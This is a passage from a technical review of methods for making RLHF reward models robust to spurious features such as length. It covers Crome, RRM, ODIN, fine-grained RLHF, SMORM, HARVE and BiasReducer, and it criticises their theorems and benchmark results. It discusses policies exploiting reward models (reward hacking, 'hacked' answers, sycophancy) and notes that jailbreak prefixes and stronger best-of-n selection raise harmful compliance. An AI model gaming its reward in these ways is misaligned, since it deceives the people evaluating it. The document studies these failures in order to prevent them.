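| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | 72.73 | 78.20 | 80.81 | 59.65 | 58.66 |
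| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.75 | 66.23 | 70.69 | 43.75 | 50.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | 65.52 | 66.95 | 72.45 | 49.34 | 53.62 |

Crome has the best average in all six rows but scores lower than RRM on Chat-Hard in three of them. Its best-known result, 87.84%, comes from a pairwise model, which beats RRM by 5.3 points. On the same base model, the gain is only 2.0 points with the Bradley–Terry version, the kind that produces a score for reinforcement learning.

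More data doesn't explain the difference, because RRM reached only 82.55% with 50% more training examples. Crome also isn't simply reproducing the choices of its editor model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 84.96% when prompted to choose the better answers directly.

Crome's gains vary by type of question. With the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model, its accuracy was 12.4 points higher than RRM's on safety and 7.1 points higher on reasoning. On the harder RewardBench 2, Crome beat the ordinary reward model on factuality (65.26% vs. 58.74%) but did worse on following precise instructions (31.87% vs. 33.75%) and on mathematics (61.75% vs. 63.93%).

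### Changes that shouldn't matter

A better test of robustness is reWordBench, which alters the text of RewardBench comparisons in ways that shouldn't change which answer is better. For instance, it adds typos or stray quotation marks, paraphrases the text, or renames the variables in a program. The benchmark wasn't public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it and reported results for 23 alterations. The ordinary pairwise model averaged 59.97%, RRM 64.68% and Crome 72.71%.

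In the paper's detailed comparison with RRM, Crome scored 9.1 points higher on average and did better on 21 of the 23 alterations. The median gain was 5.6 points, but the gains were 28 to 51 points on three alterations that put a "jailbreak" (text meant to get round a model's safety training) in front of the prompt. Crome did 31.1 points worse than RRM when the alteration appended the losing program to the end of the winning one, where the added code would never run.

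Crome ranks altered answers much better than the other models largely because it ranks all answers better. Altering the text reduced Crome's accuracy by 19.8%, only slightly less than the 21.5% for RRM and 21.8% for the ordinary model. Among the Bradley–Terry versions, the losses were 18.8%, 20.8% and 19.8%, respectively.

The evidence about length is stronger. Srivastava and colleagues selected RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was shorter than the wrong one by a minimum number of tokens.

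| Correct answer shorter by at least | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 65.25% | 68.60% | 83.08% |
| 50 tokens | 64.38% | 67.99% | 83.20% |
| 100 tokens | 63.54% | 67.74% | 83.24% |

Crome's accuracy doesn't fall as the gap widens, which we would expect if its score depended little on length. But the answers in these pairs also differ in many other ways, so the test doesn't measure leakage directly.

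### What the tie pairs contributed

Matched pairs alone can't rule out leakage, so the most relevant result for separability comes from removing or replacing the tie pairs. The researchers tried three kinds of tie pairs. The first attaches two answers to an irrelevant question, as described above. The second pairs an answer with a paraphrase of itself. The third rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content but keeps the worse answer's style. The table gives each version's gain over RRM in percentage points.

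| Pairs added to the original data | RewardBench | Chat-Hard only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-criterion edits, no ties | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Edits and irrelevant-question ties | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Edits and paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Edits and matched-content ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Edits, irrelevant-question ties and matched-content ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

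In Srivastava and colleagues' results, only one of the four versions with tie pairs, the one that combined two kinds of tie, did better than the version without them on both RewardBench and reWordBench. They write, however, that every version with tie pairs outperformed it. Two of the four did worse on RewardBench, by margins small enough to be noise, and the version they recommend, with irrelevant-question ties, did worse on reWordBench.

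The irrelevant-question ties raised the Chat-Hard score by 7.7 points and changed every other category score by 0.3 points or less. They probably teach the reward model to check whether an answer addresses the question. One-criterion edits don't teach this well, because the original and the rewrite usually address the same question.

These ties have the same gap as the borrowed ones in RRM, since a score can ignore length in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues nearly acknowledge this when they explain that their ties teach a model to reward bullet points only in answers that address the question. But a bullet point that adds nothing to a relevant answer shouldn't earn a reward either.

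Matched-content ties don't have this gap, because both answers stay with their own prompt, and they produced the largest gain on reWordBench. But the edit they depend on is difficult, and Srivastava and colleagues found that the rewritten answer often didn't exactly match the content of the better one. If the rewritten answer is still slightly worse, training on the tie label teaches the reward model to ignore a real difference. That may be why this version gained only 4.5 points on reasoning, compared with 7.0 for the edits alone.

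### The theorem behind Crome

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, includes a theorem about one-criterion edits. Srivastava and colleagues assume k criteria and ℓ spurious attributes, each of which is either present or absent. The true reward depends only on the criteria and on products of two criteria. Each edit reverses one criterion and leaves everything else alone. Many sets of weights could explain the resulting differences in reward, and the theorem concerns the set whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With m edited pairs, the error in these weights is, with high probability, at most

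c × S × (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ)/m)),

where c is about 5.7 and S is the sum of the absolute values of the true weights, leaving out a few of the largest. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm, so the bound grows very slowly even if there are thousands of them.

For a short list of criteria, the bound is too loose to be useful. S can omit fewer than k/80 large weights, so with the five criteria that Crome uses for a prompt, S includes every weight. The bound is then at least 5.7 × S × 4/5, or about 4.5S, whereas setting all the weights to zero would give an error of no more than S.

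The proof also relies on a rule that favours small weights. Like other matched pairs, the edits provide no evidence about the weights of terms that depend only on spurious attributes, so the rule sets those weights to zero. Crome's actual training has no such rule, and it starts from a network that already has preferences. Such a rule doesn't always help anyway, since it led to the solution that leaked in the earlier example with two overlapping features.

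The theorem also assumes that no spurious attribute is an effect of a criterion, so improving clarity, for instance, would never change length. But elsewhere in the same paper, Srivastava and colleagues write that changing a criterion can change spurious attributes, and they give clarity and length as an example. This is their main reason for adding tie pairs, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they omit the theorem and list formal guarantees of this kind as future work.

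### Holding length or content fixed

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, focus on one spurious attribute, length. They selected 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini make two kinds of rewrite. A content-fixed rewrite keeps the meaning but changes the length, for example by adding or removing filler. A length-fixed rewrite keeps roughly the same length but makes the content worse, for example by removing details or substituting wrong ones. Two answers count as equally long if their lengths fall in the same one of five ranges.

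A small classifier then checked whether each rewrite had changed or preserved the content as intended. It rejected about 1% of the length-fixed rewrites and far fewer of the content-fixed ones. Either GPT-4o-mini was very reliable at rewriting or the check was lenient.

The content-fixed rewrites provide a test for length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers answer A, at 300 words, to answer B, at 100 words. Kim and colleagues rewrite A at about B's length and ask the model to compare them again. If it now prefers B, its preference has flipped. They repeat this with several rewrites and calculate

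flip ratio = number of flipped preferences / number of comparisons.

A pair counts as length-biased if the ratio is above 0.5. With OpenLLaMA-3B as the reference reward model, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43%) were length-biased. The sample contained only pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, so this percentage is not an estimate for preference data in general.

The flip ratio also depends on how far apart the two answers' scores were before the rewrite. If shortening A lowers its score by 0.5, the preference flips when A was ahead by 0.3 but not when A was ahead by 2, even though the leakage is the same. The preference can also flip because the rewrite removed something useful.

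For each biased pair, Kim and colleagues add the shortened A and the original B to the training data, with B labelled as better. This label comes from the reference model's judgement at equal length and replaces a human or automated label that favoured A. The new label is wrong if the reference model misjudges the content. They also add length-fixed pairs in which the original is labelled as better than its degraded rewrite. Since GPT-4o-mini wrote the worse answer in all of these pairs, a reward model could label them correctly by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style, much as with CLAIR.

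They then trained several reward models based on OpenLLaMA-3B. The last column of the table gives accuracy on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a clearly shorter answer. Guessing would score 50% in both columns.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.6% | 24.9% |
| *ODIN*, retrained on the same base model | 49.6% | 46.3% |
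| Base language model trained on the new pairs | 48.6% | 50.8% |
| Ordinary model, all weights retrained on the new pairs | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary model, small set of added weights trained on the new pairs | 49.7% | 24.8% |

The ordinary model usually chose the longer answer even when people preferred the shorter one. Retraining all its weights removed most of that tendency, but the retrained model chose no better than chance. It seems to have stopped rewarding length without learning to recognise quality. Crome scored about 83% on its comparable test, though with a larger model and different data.

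The last two rows of the table are more informative about separability. Both models started from the same ordinary reward model and were trained on the same pairs, but only one lost its bias. The cancellation argument predicts this for training pairs of about equal length, since the result then depends on which weights training changes and how.

Kim and colleagues already had the pairs that would have addressed this. An answer and its content-fixed rewrite have the same meaning and different lengths, so they are a natural tie pair, but the method excludes ties from training.

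### Policies trained on the scores

All three teams used their reward models to improve a language model's answers. Liu and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues both used best-of-n selection and DPO. For DPO, the policy wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on that pair. Liu and colleagues did this once, and Srivastava and colleagues did it three times. This tests the reward model to some extent, because it has to judge answers the policy wrote. Only Kim and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning, using proximal policy optimization (PPO).

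The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for the judge's preference for long answers. The experiments have different set-ups, so win rates are comparable only within one experiment.

| Experiment | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
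|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one round | Ordinary | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| | *ODIN* | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| | RRM | 52.5% | 1,723 |
| DPO, three rounds | Ordinary | 52.4% | 3,572 |
| | *ODIN* | 41.5% | 1,866 |
| | RRM | 56.2% | 3,774 |
| | Crome | 59.9% | 3,445 |
| PPO | Ordinary | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| | *ODIN* | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| | Length-fixed and content-fixed pairs | 37.2% | 1,118 |

The second experiment is a partial replication of the first. RRM again produced a better policy than the ordinary reward model, but this time the policy's answers were longer instead of shorter. Srivastava and colleagues used different training data and more rounds of DPO, and either could be the cause. Crome's policy wrote answers only 4% shorter than the ordinary model's, even though length had seemed to have almost no effect on Crome's scores on RewardBench. Longer answers may sometimes be better, so these results don't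 prove that length affected the score, but they do show that a good result on fixed pairs is a poor guide to how long a policy's answers will be.

With PPO, the policy's answers became much shorter and its win rate almost doubled, even though its reward model was close to chance on RewardBench. Accuracy on RewardBench was therefore a poor predictor of what the policy would learn. The shorter answers can't fully explain the higher win rate, since the *ODIN* policy wrote equally short answers and did far worse. The reward model may have been better at judging the policy's own answers than the benchmark's.

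Best-of-n applies weaker pressure, but Srivastava and colleagues could increase it step by step by raising n. Gemma-2-9B wrote n answers to each of 2,985 prompts, each reward model chose one, and GPT-4 compared the choices. At n = 4, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28.1% of cases and the ordinary model's in 13.9%, with ties in the rest. At n = 32, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Crome's choice won about twice as often as it lost at every n, and the results against RRM were almost the same.

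The safety results are less reassuring. Srivastava and colleagues measured how often the chosen answer complied with harmful requests from WildGuardTest, which also contains harmless ones.

| Answers to choose from | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome did best, and its lead grew with n. But with all three reward models, answers became less safe as selection for reward got stronger, though the decline was slower with Crome.

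### One score for several criteria

Most of these results concern robustness, meaning whether a reward model still picks the better answer when irrelevant features change. Separability is a different property, and measuring it requires a separate score for each criterion, which none of the three methods produces. Each of Crome's edits targets a named criterion, but they all train one overall preference. If improving accuracy and improving conciseness each raise the score by 1, as they should, a rise of 1 doesn't show which one improved. A single score also can't show whether better citations make an answer seem more relevant.

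*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, a more recent paper by Lu, Yang and colleagues, has the same focus. It trains a second network to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt's intent from the answer alone. The reconstruction error is then used to steer the reward model towards judging how well an answer fits its prompt, and away from features such as length or an overly agreeable tone. This should help the reward model judge relevance, but it is less likely to help it distinguish relevance from accuracy, because an answer with the wrong date can reveal the question as clearly as one with the right date.

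Crome's edits are labeled with the criterion they target, so a developer could use them to train every head on every pair, as described earlier. The developer would need a fixed list of criteria, because Gemini writes a new list for every prompt. They would also have to leave out any ties that a rewrite had made false. In the global warming example, the accuracy upgrade made the answer longer, so the pair should not be labeled a tie on conciseness.

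## Separate reward models and separate heads for each criterion

A developer can get a separate score for each criterion by training several reward models or by putting several heads on one network. Separate models can't interfere with each other during training. Heads on a shared network take less compute to run, and each can benefit from the others' training data.

### Three reward models for three kinds of error

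Wu and colleagues trained separate reward models in a method called fine-grained RLHF. Their questions came with passages containing the relevant facts. A small language model wrote one answer to each question, and annotators marked three kinds of error: text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; facts that the passages didn't support; and missing information.

Each kind of error has its own reward model. The relevance model classifies each sub-sentence (a piece of text between commas or semicolons) and returns +1 if it detects no error and −1 if it detects one. The factuality model does the same for whole sentences. The completeness model gives the entire answer one score and learns from pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss.

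The policy receives each reward at the end of the text that the reward covers. Its reward for token t is

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tₖⱼ) · wₖ · Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log(P(aₜ) / P₀(aₜ)).

Rₖ(x, y, j) is reward model k's score for the j-th segment of answer y, and Tₖⱼ is the position of that segment's last token. The indicator 1(t = Tₖⱼ) is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the KL penalty for a single token, where P and P₀ are the token's probabilities under the current and original policies. The weights wₖ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

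A false sentence made of two relevant sub-sentences gets 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1 from the relevance and factuality models, so writing it can increase the policy's reward. One more comma could add another 0.3 without adding any content. Length also affects the total, because the formula sums the rewards instead of averaging them. If 82% of sentences pass the factuality check, each extra sentence adds 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.18) = 0.32 on average. The total factuality reward would depend on length even if the model classified every sentence correctly.

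### Separation through labels and inputs

Some of the separation in fine-grained RLHF came from the annotation rules. Annotators checked facts only in text that they had not marked as irrelevant, so text that was both irrelevant and false counted only as irrelevant. When Wu and colleagues trained the factuality model, they skipped sentences that had a relevance error but no factual error.

These rules stop one flaw from lowering two labels, and marking specific errors may also reduce halo effects. But the rules leave the factuality model with little training on irrelevant sentences. It still has to score those sentences during reinforcement learning, so its scores for them depend on how it generalises.

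The relevance model's input also separates the criteria, because it contains the question and the answer but not the passages. Whether a passage supports a claim therefore can't affect the relevance score. This holds for every answer a policy might write, unlike separation learned from training pairs. But it works only where one criterion depends on information that another doesn't need, and the relevance model could still use facts that its network learned earlier.

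The narrower judgements were also easier to predict. The completeness model predicted 70.9% of held-out comparisons correctly, compared with 57.2% for a model trained on overall preferences. The relevance and factuality models classified 69.6% and 77.8% of segments correctly. Annotators agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better overall. Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question.

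### Why the three rewards compete

Wu and colleagues compared their fine-grained policy with one trained on overall preferences. Annotators preferred the fine-grained policy's answer in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. They judged the fine-grained policy's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. The fine-grained policy also made fewer factual errors and fewer relevance errors.

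The researchers then changed the weight on relevance while keeping the other two fixed. They also removed each reward model separately. In the table, the relevance and factuality columns show the share of segments in which the reward model detected no error, and the completeness column shows the average score.

| Questions | Training reward | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
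|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Relevance weight 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| Test | Relevance weight 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| Test | Relevance weight 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 109.6 |
| Development | All three models | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 101.8 |
| Development | No relevance model | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179.3 |
| Development | No factuality model | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78.1 |
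| Development | No completeness model | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 93.9 |

Raising the relevance weight made answers shorter, less complete and less factual. Without the relevance model, the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. Without the factuality model, it tended to answer directly without using the passages, and often made things up.

The competition also appeared during training. The relevance reward rose for the first 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell and then rose. Wu and colleagues compare relevance and completeness to precision and recall, which often trade off. Adding material to an answer makes it more likely to include what the reader needs, but also to include something unnecessary.

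Separable criteria can still conflict, so this competition doesn't prove leakage. However, some of it may come from errors in the relevance model. Wu and colleagues examined 20 sub-sentences where the model disagreed with the annotators, and all of them contained background information. In some, the model rejected background that the annotators considered relevant. A policy trained on the model's scores will omit useful background, which makes its answers less complete.

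Factuality also did not simply trade off against relevance. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.2 increased factuality, but removing the relevance model reduced it. With no penalty for irrelevant text, the policy wrote answers almost twice as long, and a smaller share of their sentences passed the factuality check.

### A quality head and a length head

Of the two heads in *ODIN*, only the quality head needs human judgements, because a program can count an answer's tokens. Let Q be the quality head's score and L the length head's score. The sum of the two has to predict people's preferences:

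−log σ([Q(better) + L(better)] − [Q(worse) + L(worse)]).

A second term keeps the quality score uncorrelated with length and makes the length score follow it:

|ρ(Q, length)| − ρ(L, length),

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. The training program computes this term once for the preferred answers and once for the rejected ones. A third term, |W_Q · W_L|, pushes the two heads' weights towards right angles. All three terms had equal weight in the main experiments.

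The researchers train a length head to account for the part of people's preferences that correlates with length, then discard that head. The quality head has to account for everything else that affects preferences, including accuracy and relevance, so it isn't tied to any one criterion.

On test data, the correlation between the quality score and length was −0.03, and two measures of rank correlation were below 0.01. Accuracy remained at about 69%. Eight college students also compared answers from policies trained with *ODIN* to answers from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. They preferred the *ODIN* answers at all three lengths tested, by the largest margin among the longest answers.

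A more detailed breakdown shows that length still mattered, or at least that longer answers still tended to win.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Quality head from *ODIN* | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The quality head must therefore have scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs (0.66 × 82.4% plus 0.34 × 54.6%). The same calculation gives 78% for the ordinary model. The quality head's scores had almost no correlation with length, but they still favoured the longer answer more often than people did.

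This is possible because the correlation compares answers to different prompts, while a preference compares answers to the same prompt. In the invented example below, the two answers to each prompt differ only in length.

| Prompt | Rejected answer | Its score | Preferred answer | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 words | 0 | 200 words | 1 |
| 2 | 100 words | 1 | 200 words | 2 |
| 3 | 300 words | 0 | 400 words | 1 |
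| 4 | 300 words | 1 | 400 words | 2 |

The correlation between length and score is zero within the rejected answers and within the preferred ones. Yet for every prompt, the longer answer scores one point higher. The Bradley–Terry loss allows this because it compares only answers to the same prompt. A network can therefore avoid the correlation penalty by lowering its scores for prompts that usually get long answers. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning would still favour the longer answer to each prompt.

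Computing the correlation from differences between answers to the same prompt would close this gap. It would not guarantee that the score is invariant to length, since the score could still rise with length up to 300 words and fall afterwards. It would also penalise the score for reflecting a real tendency for longer answers to be better. A tie pair avoids both problems for the answers it contains, because they differ in length but are equal in quality.

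The quality head may depend on length less than the 73% suggests, because longer answers can be better. In the experiments with RRM and Crome, policies trained with *ODIN* also wrote much shorter answers than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, so the penalty seems to reduce the effect of length in practice.

### Heads that learn from each other

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue for keeping a connection between heads. Their method, SMORM, puts two kinds of head on one network. One gives an overall score and learns from preferences. The other predicts separate ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. If f is the network's list of numbers for an answer, the loss is

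average of −log σ(w_S · [f(better) − f(worse)]) + average of ‖W_M f(answer) − ratings‖²,

where w_S is the overall head's weights and W_M is the attribute heads' weights. The answers with attribute ratings don't have to be the same ones that people compared, which helps because detailed ratings are scarce. HelpSteer2, a dataset of ratings by people, has only about 20,000 examples.

The paper's first theorem connects the overall score r_S to the average of the K attribute scores, r_M. For every answer,

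r_M ≥ c · r_S − ε.

If c is positive and ε is small, a high overall score guarantees a reasonable average on the attributes. The theorem assumes that the numbers in f are bounded, that they vary in every direction, and that the overall score is positively related to the attribute ratings taken together. More precisely, let μ be the average of f(better) − f(worse), let Σ_M be the average of ffᵀ over the rated answers, and let C_M be the average of f multiplied by the ratings. Then

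α = μᵀ Σ_M⁻¹ C_M

has one entry for each attribute, and the sum of the entries must not be negative. The constant c is proportional to that sum.

The theorem is weaker than it looks because nothing in it makes ε small. Both scores are weighted sums of the same bounded numbers, so r_M − c · r_S is also bounded, and an inequality of this form holds for any two heads and any value of c if ε is large enough. The assumption about correlation makes c positive or zero, but it doesn't limit ε. With c = 0.5 and ε = 3, for instance, an overall score of 2 guarantees only that the attributes average at least −2.

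The guarantee also covers only the average. An answer rated 5 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness has the same average as one rated 3 for both. A higher overall score raises the lower bound on the average but doesn't ensure that the average itself is higher.

The correlation assumption conflicts with full separation between the overall head and the attributes. If a developer removed every correlation between them, as *ODIN* tries to do for length, α and c would both be zero, and the bound would give no information about the attributes. But the assumption doesn't require the attributes to be correlated with each other. For example, if the overall score is the sum of two independent criteria, it is positively correlated with both. A developer could therefore keep an overall head that responds to every criterion and still try to make the criterion heads separable from one another.

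According to a second theorem, training both kinds of head together makes each more accurate, because each provides information about the network's shared weights. Zhang and colleagues base this on the same positive correlation, but the proof squares the relevant quantities, so a negative correlation would contribute just as much. The argument is really that related tasks help each other, and it doesn't distinguish useful shared features from those that cause leakage.

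The experimental results are stronger than the theory. With Mistral-7B as the base model and the smaller of two training sets, the average attribute score was higher for the better answer in 66.0% of RewardBench comparisons when the attribute heads were trained alone. This rose to 79.9% when they were trained jointly with the overall head on a shared network. With Gemma-2B, joint training raised the overall head's accuracy from 64.2% to 71.0%.

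Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on prompts from outside the reward models' dataset, and measured true quality with a larger reward model. With *ODIN*, measured quality rose modestly under best-of-n selection but fell during reinforcement learning. With SMORM, it rose in both cases. Averaging the scores of two separately trained networks, one for overall preference and one for attributes, worked well in reinforcement learning but did worse than the preference model alone in best-of-n selection, apparently because the attribute model was weak.

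These tests measure whether the combined scores pick better answers, not whether the correctness score changes when only verbosity does, so SMORM's heads could benefit each other and still leak. In the earlier two-feature example, a head leaked because citation quality and length had overlapping directions in the network. Joint training can increase or decrease such overlap, and neither theorem establishes which will happen.

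### A label for every criterion in every pair

Training every head on every pair requires a label for each criterion, even when the pair ties on it. In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded a win, loss or tie for each pair of images on five measures: a person's choice, an automated aesthetic score, how well the image matched its prompt, and two automated measures of overall preference. They then trained an image generator with a version of DPO, giving the generator the five outcomes as an extra input.

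Their target for the probability that image A beats image B is

σ(Σᵢ wᵢ γᵢ [rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B)]),

where γᵢ is 1 if A wins on measure i, −1 if it loses and 0 if they tie. An image can therefore win overall without training the generator to copy its weaknesses. When Jang and colleagues used only pairs in which the measures disagreed, their method's images beat the original generator's in 77.0% of comparisons on average, compared with 59.0% for ordinary DPO.

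When a pair ties on a measure here, γᵢ is 0 and the measure drops out of the formula, so nothing pushes its two scores together as the tie loss T would. The images weren't matched pairs, and four of the five labels came from other models. The method prevents a preference on one measure from reversing the training signal on another, but it doesn't teach any score to ignore changes in the other measures.

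The trained generator could emphasise one measure at a time, which gives some idea of how separate the measures were. When it emphasised aesthetics alone, its images beat the original generator's 95.8% of the time on aesthetics and 49.3% of the time on matching the prompt. When it emphasised matching the prompt, its images won 59.0% of the time on that measure and 76.5% of the time on aesthetics. The generator had different settings for the two measures, but changing the setting for one also affected the other.

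Jang and colleagues also found that aesthetics, which was easier to learn, could crowd out the match to the prompt. They reduced this by randomly replacing some outcomes with ties during training. A reward model with many heads could have a similar problem if easy criteria such as brevity dominated the shared network, so a developer would need to check each head's accuracy.

### Removing a direction after training

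A developer can also try to repair a trained reward model. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes only the weights of the final linear layer. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one that has a specific flaw, such as invented authority or missing caveats. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini added one flaw to each while preserving its length and structure. The two answers differ in length by about 1% on average, so these are close to matched pairs.

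HARVE starts with the pairs that fool a reward model into scoring the hacked answer higher. For each type of flaw, it averages the difference between the network's numbers for the hacked and good answers, which gives a direction v. It then combines the directions for three or four types of flaw and removes part of the head's weights w along them:

w_new = w − αPw,

where Pw is the part of w that lies along those directions. With α = 1, the edited head no longer responds to them at all.

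In the two-feature example, training on matched pairs alone gave a citation head with weights (1, 0), and length had the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction with α = 1 gives (0.64, −0.48). Length no longer raises the score, but the effect of one unit of citation quality falls from 1 to 0.64. These weights are 0.64 times the (1, −0.75) that training with tie pairs produced, so the two heads would rank every pair of answers the same way. A developer who combined this score with others would have to give it more weight to make up for the smaller scale.

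Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each of eight reward models, with values from 1.10 to 2.50. Because every value is above 1, the edited heads penalise the directions that they used to reward. That makes sense for invented authority, which should lower a score, but it would be wrong for length in a citation score. With α = 1.25, the head in the example becomes (0.55, −0.6), and each extra unit of length lowers the score by 0.15.

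The researchers also measured how much the hacking directions overlapped with style. They estimated a style direction by comparing the longest quarter of good answers with the shortest quarter, then calculated its cosine with each hacking direction. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine averaged 0.40 across the eight models and ranged from 0.17 to 0.65. This overlap is substantial, because two unrelated directions in such a large network would normally have a cosine close to zero. Still, at a cosine of 0.40, style accounts for only 16% of the squared length of the hacking direction. Length itself played a smaller part, since an answer's position along the style direction had an average correlation of 0.20 with the difference in token count.

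Removing the style direction alone reduced accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the part of the hacking direction unrelated to style increased accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction increased it by 16.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that hacking comes from style and specific flaws interacting. But the head is linear, so it can't represent an interaction between directions. The larger gain could instead come from the geometry of the edit, and because accuracy rises only when a change is large enough to reverse a pair's order.

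Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by an average of 24.0 points according to the detailed results, although the text gives 21.1. The text also reports that accuracy on the other flaws improved for all eight models, but the detailed results show declines of 0.4, 1.6 and 1.9 points for three of them. Accuracy fell further on some other tasks. On the hard version of RM-Bench, a benchmark that puts style in conflict with correctness, one model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, and another's in code fell from 44.2% to 37.1%. Average RM-Bench accuracy rose for seven of the eight models, but the researchers had taken RM-Bench into account when they chose α. They did not train a policy with any of the edited reward models.

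### Choosing which attributes to remove

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a later method from some of the same researchers, handles seven named attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). It first trains a small encoder on the reward model's internal numbers, with one output for each attribute. The encoder learns from natural differences, such as word counts, and from rewrites that raise or lower an attribute. An extra output captures what all the rewrites have in common. This should keep the editor's style, a problem with CLAIR, out of the named attributes.

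For each attribute a, BiasReducer calculates C, the covariance between the reward model's internal numbers and the encoder's output z for that attribute. It then edits the head:

w_new = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C.

With λ = 1, the edited score has zero covariance with z on the data used to calculate C. Like the correlation penalty in *ODIN*, this removes a linear relationship on one dataset but doesn't guarantee that the score will stay the same when the attribute changes. The edit also depends on how well z measures the attribute, and the average correlation between each encoder output and its intended attribute was 0.55. The reported "leakage" of 0.07 to 0.08 refers to correlations between the encoder's outputs and the wrong attributes. It doesn't measure how much a reward changes when only one attribute of an answer does.

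BiasReducer picks the strength λ, which may not be 1, that changes the scores most while reducing accuracy on ordinary preferences by no more than two percentage points. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward depends on them and how much each edit would change the scores. This requires the dataset's answers but not its preference labels.

BiasReducer can then apply up to four edits in sequence, and a later edit can partly undo an earlier one. In the two-feature example, removing length changed the head's weights from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). If a developer then removes tone, which has the direction (0, 1) in this example, the weights become (0.64, 0), and each unit of length again raises the score, this time by 0.38. BiasReducer checks the combined head's accuracy after each edit, but not whether the score is still uncorrelated with the attributes removed earlier.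 HARVE avoids this problem by removing all its directions at once.

The table gives average accuracy for five reward models. The fine-tuned versions are the same models trained further, either on rewrites that changed one attribute or with a version of RRM.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard version | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuned on rewrites | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
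| Fine-tuned with RRM | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

The largest gain is on Arena-StyleConflict, which contains only pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one had at least as much formatting, but the resulting accuracy of 50.8% is about what guessing would achieve. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, reducing the preference for long answers didn't make the reward models good at recognising quality. A head that only penalised length would score 100% on this benchmark, so even high accuracy wouldn't show that the score ignores length.

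Liu and colleagues also used an edited Mistral-7B reward model to train two policies by reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the policies' answers from 1 to 10 and judged how often the answers were needlessly wordy or sycophantic.

| Policy | Training reward | Quality | Wordiness | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
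| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both policies gave shorter and less sycophantic answers when trained with the edited reward than with the original, with no meaningful loss of quality. Qwen's answers were still slightly longer and wordier than before training. As with HARVE, the edits changed a single overall score. Each head of a reward model with several criteria is also linear, so a developer could make similar edits to a citation head or a relevance head, but would have to choose different attributes to remove from each. Length, for example, should not affect a citation score but has to affect a brevity score.

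## What optimising a policy does to separated criteria

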